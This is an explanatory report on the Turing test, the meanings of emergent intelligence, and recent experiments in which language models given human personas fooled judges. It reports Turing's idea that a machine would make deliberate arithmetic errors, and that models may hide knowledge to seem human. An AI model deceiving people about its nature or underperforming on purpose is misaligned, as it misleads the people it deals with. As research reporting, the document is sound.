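# Whether the Turing test can detect emergent intelligence in AI systems, and what other measures might be needed

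## What is the Turing test, and what is emergent intelligence?

The Turing test measures machine intelligence by having a judge converse by text and try to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he called it the imitation game. For most of its history, no program came close to passing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass for human in some versions of the test, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, although researchers dispute how meaningful those versions are. These models also have abilities that nobody programmed into them, which researchers often call "emergent". Emergent intelligence is a narrower idea, and whether a conversation could reveal it depends on what the test measures and which of several meanings of "emergent" a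 writer intends.

### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing started from the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game because he found it too vague. Answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and receives typed answers, so their voices can't identify them. The interrogator must then say which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth.

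A machine then takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often in this game as in the one between a man and a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the simpler form that most people now know, in which the interrogator questions a machine and a person and must say which is which.

Turing favors typed questions because they keep looks and physical strength out of the contest and let the interrogator ask about almost any field of human activity. In his sample dialogue, the machine declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764. Its answer, 105621, is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it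 away.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

People have often mistaken this forecast for the pass mark. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) traces the mistake to, among others, the organisers of a 2014 event who announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the percentage and the length of the conversation as settings that an experimenter can adjust, and which Turing fixed only for his prediction. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, quotes a much more cautious estimate from a 1952 radio broadcast,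 in which Turing allowed "at least 100 years" before a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred. The two predictions need not conflict, since fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is far easier.

The pass mark is less clear. Temtsin and colleagues return to Turing's wording and compare the machine's score with the man's. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40 out of 100 games, the machine must fool them in at least 40 out of 100 to pass. Most recent experiments instead use 50%, the result expected from guessing, but Turing never named that figure as a standard.

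Turing wanted ordinary people as judges. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) connects this with his remark in a 1948 report that how far we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. An expert who can explain a machine's behaviour has little temptation to see intelligence in it. The result of the game can therefore depend on the choice of judges as well as on the machine.

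### Three-party and two-party tests

Turing described several versions of the test. The earliest, from the 1948 report, used chess. As Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) recount in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, a rather poor player exchanged moves with an unseen opponent in another room and tried to tell whether it was another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carried out by hand. The 1950 game, with its two hidden players, came next. In the 1952 broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury. The jurors would judge many times, sometimes facing a man and sometimes a machine, and the machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of them.

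Modern experiments follow one of two patterns. In a three-party test, the judge questions a human and a machine at the same time and decides which is the human. The usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine. Random guessing would give 50%. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine.

Scores from two-party and three-party tests mean different things. In a two-party test, a trusting judge may call nearly everyone human, including machines, so the rate at which judges call a machine human means little without the rate for real people. This trust gives the machine no advantage in a three-party test, because the judge must decide which player is the human and which is the machine. Temtsin and colleagues consider the three-party version more rigorous and point out that it is the only one for which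 Turing supplied a standard of comparison.

### Machines that learn

Turing estimated that sixty programmers working at his own pace would need fifty years to write a program by hand that could pass the test. He suggested instead building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, and he foresaw that its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Gonçalves reads Turing as barring any machine built specially to pass. The best evidence for this reading is a 1951 lecture in which Turing said it would be a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into an intended form. But the reading is hard to reconcile with the 1952 broadcast, in which he allowed the computer "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man.

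Today's language models learn, though not much as a child does. A model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. In pre-training, the first stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. They design the network's structure and the rule for adjusting it, but they do not write in the grammar, facts or skills. "Scale" means the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that this computing power has been growing about fivefold a year for the leading language models. As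 scale increases, models' ability to predict text improves smoothly and regularly. Their performance on any one task can change much more unevenly, according to a guide from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

In writing about AI, "emergent" most often describes an ability that jumps with scale. CSET traces the popularity of this meaning to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper mainly by researchers at Google, which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. A common example is adding three-digit numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites figures in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that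 an ability that improves steadily does not count as emergent in this sense. Whether anyone trained the model for the ability makes no difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a dispute among researchers over whether the jumps are real or result from how the abilities are scored. Some writers also apply the term to jumps that have little to do with scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step.

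Other authors call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues list studies that make this claim about a grasp of numbers, reasoning by analogy and legal reasoning. But it is hard to know what a model was not trained for. Its training text contains sums, analogies and a great deal of law, so "nobody trained for it" may describe the developers' intentions better than the contents of the training data. CSET uses the word more broadly, calling every ability that a neural network acquires emergent because people design only the network's structure and the training algorithm. That is a fair description of the technology, but it doesn't distinguish some of a network's abilities from others.

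Emergence has an older meaning in the study of complex systems, where it refers to a reorganisation inside a system that allows a simpler description of it. Krakauer and colleagues illustrate this with fluids. Following a fluid molecule by molecule would require the position and momentum of every particle, but fluid dynamics can predict the fluid's behaviour from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. A description like this, which leaves out detail that isn't needed for prediction, is called a coarse-graining. A language model would show this kind of emergence if compact internal variables had formed in training and produced its answers, so that one could predict its behaviour from them without tracking billions of parameters.

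An ability can be emergent in one of these ways and not in the others. Krakauer and colleagues mention a program that fails until its final part is in place and then suddenly works, though nothing inside it has reorganised. A fluid has a simpler description without any sudden change. And an ability that nobody aimed at may improve too gradually from one model to the next for a graph to show a jump.

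### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

A capability is a kind of task that a system can do under some reasonable set-up, even if no one has seen it do so. Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as the "internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems". By this definition, a system has emergent intelligence if it uses compact general concepts, formed during its development, to solve many kinds of problem. Their example is the inverse square law, the rule that an effect weakens with the square of the distance. Physicists extended it by analogy from gravity to electricity and sound with little change.

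A pocket calculator has capability without intelligence. It beats any human at arithmetic using efficient methods, but engineers built in each method, and the calculator cannot relate one to another or adapt one to a new purpose. Its capability is not emergent either. A neural network that found its own compact method of addition but could do nothing else would have an emergent capability, but not emergent intelligence, because it lacks breadth.

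The definition can be challenged because it makes economy part of intelligence. Someone who judges by results would rate a system just as highly if it solved the same number of problems by storing a huge number of methods. Krakauer and colleagues, who argue that nobody has yet shown emergent intelligence in language models, accept that for any elegant procedure there is a brute-force one that does the same job. If so, two systems could give identical answers while only one had emergent intelligence, and a judge in the imitation game, who sees only the answers, could not tell which one.

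This report covers intelligence, not consciousness. The definition of emergent intelligence does not depend on whether a system feels anything, and finding emergent intelligence would not settle that question. Turing similarly granted that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking how well a machine could play the imitation game.

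### What it takes to detect a property

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is supposed to measure. A history exam has less of it if the marks depend mostly on handwriting. A test meant to detect a property should therefore give few false positives (reporting the property where it is absent) and few false negatives (missing it where it is present). Its score should also change when the property changes, and stay the same when only something else does.

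| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Few false positives | The test credits a system with intelligence that it lacks | People see a mind behind the stock replies of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s |
| Few false negatives | The test misses intelligence that is there | An intelligent machine refuses to lie, admits to being a machine, and fails |
| A score that moves with the property | Differences in score do not reflect differences in intelligence | Two models of very different ability fool judges equally often |

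Meeting one requirement is easy if the others do not matter. For example, a judge who calls every player in a two-party test a machine will never produce a false positive, but will miss every intelligent machine.

Both kinds of error also affect benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark questions may have appeared in many models' training data, so a high score can reflect memorised answers. False negatives are harder to notice. CSET points out that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics with no further training, so a test without that instruction would understate the model's ability. CSET adds that such tests can generally show that a capability is present, but not that it is absent.

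According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading of Turing, if a machine can sustain the conversation, we have good grounds for thinking it intelligent, but a machine that cannot may still be intelligent, so the test could miss it. Turing himself asked whether machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play the game well.

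## Do AI systems now pass the Turing test?

Some language models now pass the three-party test, but reliably only when their instructions describe a person to play. Jones and Bergen, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games when the model played an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that character, they picked it in 36% of games. But in a stricter experiment with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, 36 of 37 judges identified the machine.

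Most earlier reports of success came from two-party tests. *Who are you?* (2026) describes two of them. In one, judges thought GPT-4 with its best prompt was human in 49.7% of conversations, compared with 66% for real people. In the other, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, and they correctly identified bots 60% of the time. Judges did better when they could compare the machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests of older language models in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

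### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen released their first results as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published the full study in May 2026. They ran the same experiment on 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, and on 158 people with an average age of 39 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered their hypotheses, or filed them in advance, so that they could not pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

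Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and could send one message at a time, each up to 300 characters long. After at most five minutes, the judge had to pick the human, say how confident they were and give a reason. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that instant answers would not give it away. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in a little over four minutes.

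Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young introvert who knows internet culture. They chose the persona prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results are for the strongest pairings they found rather than for a typical chatbot. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with only the minimal prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows fixed rules.

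| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific participants | Overall win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

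The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The choice of model made less difference. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was only 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, and neither model did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Jones and Bergen argue that the models passed even though they needed a persona. Every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some programming or instruction, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train this behaviour into a model so that it did not need the prompt. These are fair points about whether the models passed, but they do not settle who should get the credit. The minimal prompt gave the models the goal, and they did not work out how to reach it. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

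### What the judges asked about

Judges made small talk about daily life or personal details in 61% of games, and probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% of games, they asked a player outright whether it was human. Only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the sums and chess problems in Turing's sample dialogue.

The popular questions were not especially useful. Judges tended to do worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences, which people have described at length in the text that models learn from. They did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make the model drop its instructions. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen note that those who did may simply have been more skilful.

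Of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, 27% concerned style, such as typing errors and word choice, and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Some judges could offer only a gut feeling. The most reliable reasons were how directly a player handled questions and whether the player lacked knowledge that an AI would have. A model may therefore have to avoid showing some of its knowledge to be judged human. Expectations about AI also helped ELIZA, which some judges picked as the human because they thought an AI would not be so sarcastic or rude.

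The students were better judges than the Prolific participants. They were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen compared, so their greater use of logic and mathematics questions doesn't explain the gap. Sharing a campus and its slang with the human players may have helped them. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often did not consistently improve accuracy.

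### Longer conversations

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 15-minute games because five minutes gives a judge little time. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

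The extra time may have helped judges a little, but they still did not beat chance against either language model. LLaMa is the only language model that Prolific participants faced at both lengths, and it won 65% of their five-minute games and 56% of their 15-minute games. That drop could be due to chance, but judges in the five-minute experiments also did better against LLaMa in games that lasted longer. However, judges in the 15-minute games who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

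Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit. Their 36 participants in Finland played in Finnish against OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail, because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. It passed by their criterion. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong, and the researchers counted three as undecided because they had marked their answers as uncertain.

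The judges' knowledge of their own language misled them. In 23 of the assessments they made after individual questions, they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Only two of these assessments were right and 15 were wrong, because the machine had usually written the more colloquial answer.

ChatGPT 5.2 also wrote its own persona. When Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt, it proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, hesitates, forgets details and avoids balanced arguments. This newer model could evidently work out what seems human, at least when asked to plan first. The set-up may have helped it in other ways. The software gave the model the approximate length of the human's answer so that it could match it, and participants had to judge one game while answering questions in another. Despite the long sessions, the median judge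 asked only five questions.

### What the win rates prove

A win rate is an estimate that depends partly on luck. Even if judges guess at random, the machine will rarely win exactly half of the games. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a true win rate *p* and *n* games, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If judges guess at random in 100 games, for example, it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of such experiments would give a win rate within two standard errors of the true rate, which here means between 40% and 60%.

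In 100 games, 73 wins would be 4.6 standard errors above chance. Random guessing would produce a result that high only a few times in a million. But 56 wins would be only 1.2 standard errors above chance and would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 46% to 66%, so the machine might be slightly less convincing than the human players or considerably more so.

Jones and Bergen had about 250 games for each model with the persona prompt, which reduces the standard error to about 3 percentage points. GPT-4.5's 73% is therefore more than seven standard errors above chance. LLaMa's 56% is almost exactly two standard errors above chance, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The 56% also describes neither group of participants well, because it averages 45% with students and 65% with Prolific participants. The gap between the groups is about three times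 its own standard error, so it is probably real.

LLaMa won 49 of 108 games with the students. This is not significantly below 50%, so Jones and Bergen count it as a pass, but it does not show that LLaMa was as convincing as the humans. With so few games, the result is consistent with any true win rate from about 36% to 55%, and at the lower end judges would correctly identify the human nearly two times in three.

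This kind of criterion makes small experiments easier to pass. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of 76 games (42%) against Prolific participants, which was also not significantly below chance. The same rate over 300 games would have been a clear failure. Jones and Bergen do not call it a robust pass, because the students caught the model much more often. The Finnish experiment was smaller still, and the model would have passed even if 22 of the 33 decided verdicts (two-thirds) had been right.

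Jones and Bergen recognise the problem and use ELIZA as a check. If the judges had all been careless or guessing, they would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, but they picked it 27 percentage points less often than that. Such a large gap shows that the experiment could detect a very unconvincing machine, but not that it could detect one only slightly less convincing than a person.

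To support a claim of equality, researchers would need to decide in advance how large a difference to ignore, then show that the true rate lies within that margin. If they chose 45% to 55%, even a machine that won exactly half its games would need to play about 385 for its 95% range to fit inside those limits. No model in these experiments played that many games with the same prompt. Showing that judges cannot beat chance is easier, since only the lower end of the range matters. GPT-4.5's range with the persona prompt is about 67% to 78%, well above 50%.

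But a 73% win rate means that judges could tell the two players apart, even though they usually mistook which one was human. Anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might regularly beat another in the same game. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. Turing's own standard sets no upper limit on the win rate, so it avoids this problem.

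### The stricter test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's 1950 paper as closely as possible. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they ran 37 games in which GPT-4-Turbo posed as a human and another 37 in which a man posed as a woman, the comparison Turing had called for. Because Turing preferred non-expert judges, they kept members of the computer science and philosophy departments out of the machine games.

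Each judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each player, and first practised on a simple chatbot. The conversation had no time limit. To give a verdict, the judge stuck a note reading "computer" on one laptop and one reading "human" on the other.

Judges correctly identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%) and the computer in 36 of 37 (97%). The difference is so large that the small sample hardly matters, and the judges' true accuracy against the computer was probably at least 86%. Games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and games between a man and a woman lasted 24 minutes. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes.

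The choice of pass mark doesn't explain why this result differs from the one in San Diego. Judges did no better than chance at identifying the man, so a 50% standard would have led to the same conclusion. The experiments also differed in the model, the prompt, the time limit and the judges.

GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the models that passed, and it is closer to GPT-4o, which won only 21% of its games in San Diego. Its persona was also less natural. The New Zealand prompt described a student at the university but called for both "formal language" and frequent grammatical errors, whereas the San Diego persona used slang and the Finnish prompt said not to write too formally. The New Zealand prompt also told GPT-4-Turbo to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do without other software. Changing the prompt shifted GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points, so a weak prompt could explain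 much of GPT-4-Turbo's failure.

The time limit is a less likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues argue that five minutes is too short for judges to examine the players properly, and their judges usually wanted more time. But newer models passed 15-minute tests in the American experiment and even longer ones in the Finnish experiment. Game length did not predict judges' accuracy in New Zealand either, but they gave only one wrong verdict in the machine games, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

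Differences between the judges probably affected the results too. ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s, won 23% of its five-minute games and 17% of its 15-minute games in the American experiments, while GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable system, won 3% in New Zealand. An old model and a poor prompt cannot easily explain why GPT-4-Turbo did worse than ELIZA. The New Zealand judges came to a laboratory, rehearsed the procedure and played one game each while an experimenter watched by video, so they may have taken more care than people who played several rounds online. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test old and new models with both kinds of prompt and the same kind of judge.

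### Judging answers without asking questions

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested imitation beyond conversation. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. According to the study's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, judges in the main tests saw a finished answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or an AI, without being able to ask questions.

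This resembles a two-party test, so the results should include both how often judges recognised human answers and how often they recognised AI answers. A judge who guessed or gave the same verdict every time would average 50% across the two rates.

| Task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption for an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Giving a word associated with another word | 58% | 47% | 53% |
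| Holding a conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming the main colour of an image | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three things in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Moving the eyes around an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The human judges did only slightly better than chance on every task. With this many tests, even an advantage of a few points is probably real, so the AI systems narrowly failed the test. Many of the systems were old, including GPT-3 and specialised captioning programs. Their skill at imitation was only weakly related to their scores on ordinary benchmarks. For example, the captioning model GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on a standard measure of caption quality, but judges found BLIP's captions harder to tell from human ones.

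Some of the AI judges were much better than people. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into two groups. On captions, the classifier recognised 72% of human answers and 83% of AI answers without seeing the images. In the conversation task, the classifier was given one sentence at a time, while people read the whole conversation. It recognised 65% of human sentences and 67% of AI sentences. It detected Blenderbot most easily, although people found that chatbot the hardest to detect.

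The comparison was uneven, because the classifiers had learned from far more labelled answers than people had seen. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues gave people a few examples with feedback and cut the classifier's training to match. People then did better on captions, the classifier did better on word associations, and the two were about level on conversation. AI models without special training can be poor judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy and the best reached 63%, compared with 73% for people.

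People became much better judges when they could ask their own questions. In a live three-party version that Zhang and colleagues ran on a phone app, judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. Some of the model's replies were refusals that stated it was an AI, and the length and timing of its replies may also have helped judges identify it. The researchers then ran 188 trials with 28 people, using Llama-3-70B-Instruct with its safeguards disabled. Judges made mistakes this time, but fewer as the conversations grew longer.

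## Does passing the test show intelligence?

Passing the Turing test is evidence of intelligence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how easily a system without intelligence could also pass. In principle, a machine could hold a perfect conversation by looking up every reply. Such a machine would be too large to fit in the universe, but simpler tricks might be enough for a short chat with an untrained judge. They are less likely to work in a long examination by experts, so passing one would be much stronger evidence.

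### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that good conversation can never guarantee intelligence. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else. He first removed the judge from the test, because programs like ELIZA can fool judges and judges might reject an intelligent machine for its style. That left the strongest form of the idea behind the test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

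Block then described a machine that could do this without any intelligence:

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words.
2. Keep only the strings that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. A huge team of clever programmers could do this in principle, perhaps by asking each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
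3. Record these strings on tape.
4. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. When the judge types another sentence, C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had already thought of. He compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

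Block rejected the objection that programmers deserve the credit for any machine's intelligence. He argued that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as children do even though their parents helped to produce it. He would still have called the lookup machine unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing is too simple. He admitted that he could not say exactly what richer processing would involve, but suggested that it might mean applying abstract principles. Such principles resemble the compact general concepts in Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergent intelligence.

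Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. In his view, a machine need not work like a human brain. He ruled out only some ways of producing behaviour, and accepted that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions his intuition about the lookup machine, suggesting that the machine might deserve credit for some intelligence because it does process information, though inefficiently.

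### Why the machine could not exist

Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He did not think this mattered, because a single imaginable exception refutes the claim that intelligence simply is the ability to converse sensibly. But a machine that cannot exist will never produce a false positive in a real test. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing's 1952 broadcast remarks suggest a similar reply, based on the practical limits of storage.

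In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a conversation would have to be to rule out a lookup machine. The first of his argument's two steps infers a general ability from a sample of conversations. If most darts thrown at random land in the red part of a board, red probably covers much of the board. Likewise, suppose a judge picks *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones. If the machine can handle no more than half of the possible conversations, the probability that it will handle at least three-quarters of the sample is less than e^(−*k*/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

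The second step concerns storage. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles both the number of plausible conversations and the size of a table that covers half of them. Shieber calculated that the universe could store at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that big could cover conversations of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the universe could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, Shieber (2014) later shortened the estimate by allowing for the time that information takes to travel.

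Real language models have far less storage. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the San Diego experiments, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's arithmetic, a lookup table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 43 characters, or eight or nine words. A model that can keep up a sensible conversation for 15 minutes must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

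Shieber claimed only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have proved that passing the test is enough for intelligence. His first step also depends on random sampling, whereas real judges choose their questions. The San Diego judges relied heavily on small talk, so a machine good at little else could have done well. Shieber recognised that a questioner who stays on a topic the machine's makers have prepared for learns nothing about its general ability.

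Shieber's storage argument also does not rule out unintelligent programs much smaller than a giant lookup table. A program with thousands of unrelated tricks, each good for one kind of remark, could fit on an ordinary computer. Block suggested a hybrid that combined a small table with tricks like ELIZA's. It would not need to converse perfectly, because real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. Such a hybrid is a more realistic source of false positives than the giant table.

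### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) raised an objection that applies to all programs, whereas Block's argument was aimed at one very crude kind. Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match and copy symbols until he has a reply to pass back, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He has done what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

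The best-known response is that Searle is only one part of a system. He does not understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, might. Searle replied that he could memorise the whole book and work outdoors, and he still would not understand any Chinese. His critics answer that his head would then contain a second system whose understanding he did not share. Others argue that a program could understand words if it controlled a robot that could see and handle the things the words refer to, but Searle held that the robot's camera would only supply more symbols.

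Another reply is that the intuition may be unreliable. Block, who had used a similar example himself, reports an objection from the philosopher William Lycan. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only other molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience. So failing to find understanding in a system's parts may be weak evidence that the whole lacks it. Block thought that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, depending on how their internal states cause one another.

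The Chinese room argument matters less for emergent intelligence than for understanding. A system that had developed its own general concepts could meet Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergent intelligence whether or not it understood the language it used.

### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that today's language models already have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (not the Bergen who ran the San Diego experiments). They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

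Chen and colleagues' main argument is that, in fairness, we should judge machines' intelligence the way we judge other people's. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". We go by how people behave, talk and solve problems. No single test is conclusive, but the evidence adds up.

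Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three grades, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest grade, named for the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert grade requires gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman grade requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two grades, and they do not require the third because very few people reach it. Even if adopting a persona can inflate a model's win rate in the Turing test, it cannot enable the model to solve olympiad problems, so their case does not depend on that test alone.

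Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections, including these three:

- **Models have no body.** Neither would an alien who spoke to us only by radio, yet we would call it intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story points out a tension here. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when critics include tasks that involve movement.
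- **Models state falsehoods with confidence.** People also have false memories and biases, and we do not conclude that they lack intelligence.
- **Models need far more examples than children do.** A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took a single year.

The chess comparison works if intelligence means what a system can do now. It is less convincing if intelligence means having general concepts, because a system that needs a huge number of examples may rely on many narrow patterns instead. Two players of equal strength could differ in this way, and their results against familiar opponents might not show the difference.

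### The replies to Chen and colleagues

*Nature* later published replies. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) It cites a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen. Few would infer from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

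Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. This weakens the comparison between human and machine errors, because people can often tell when they have too little evidence to be sure.

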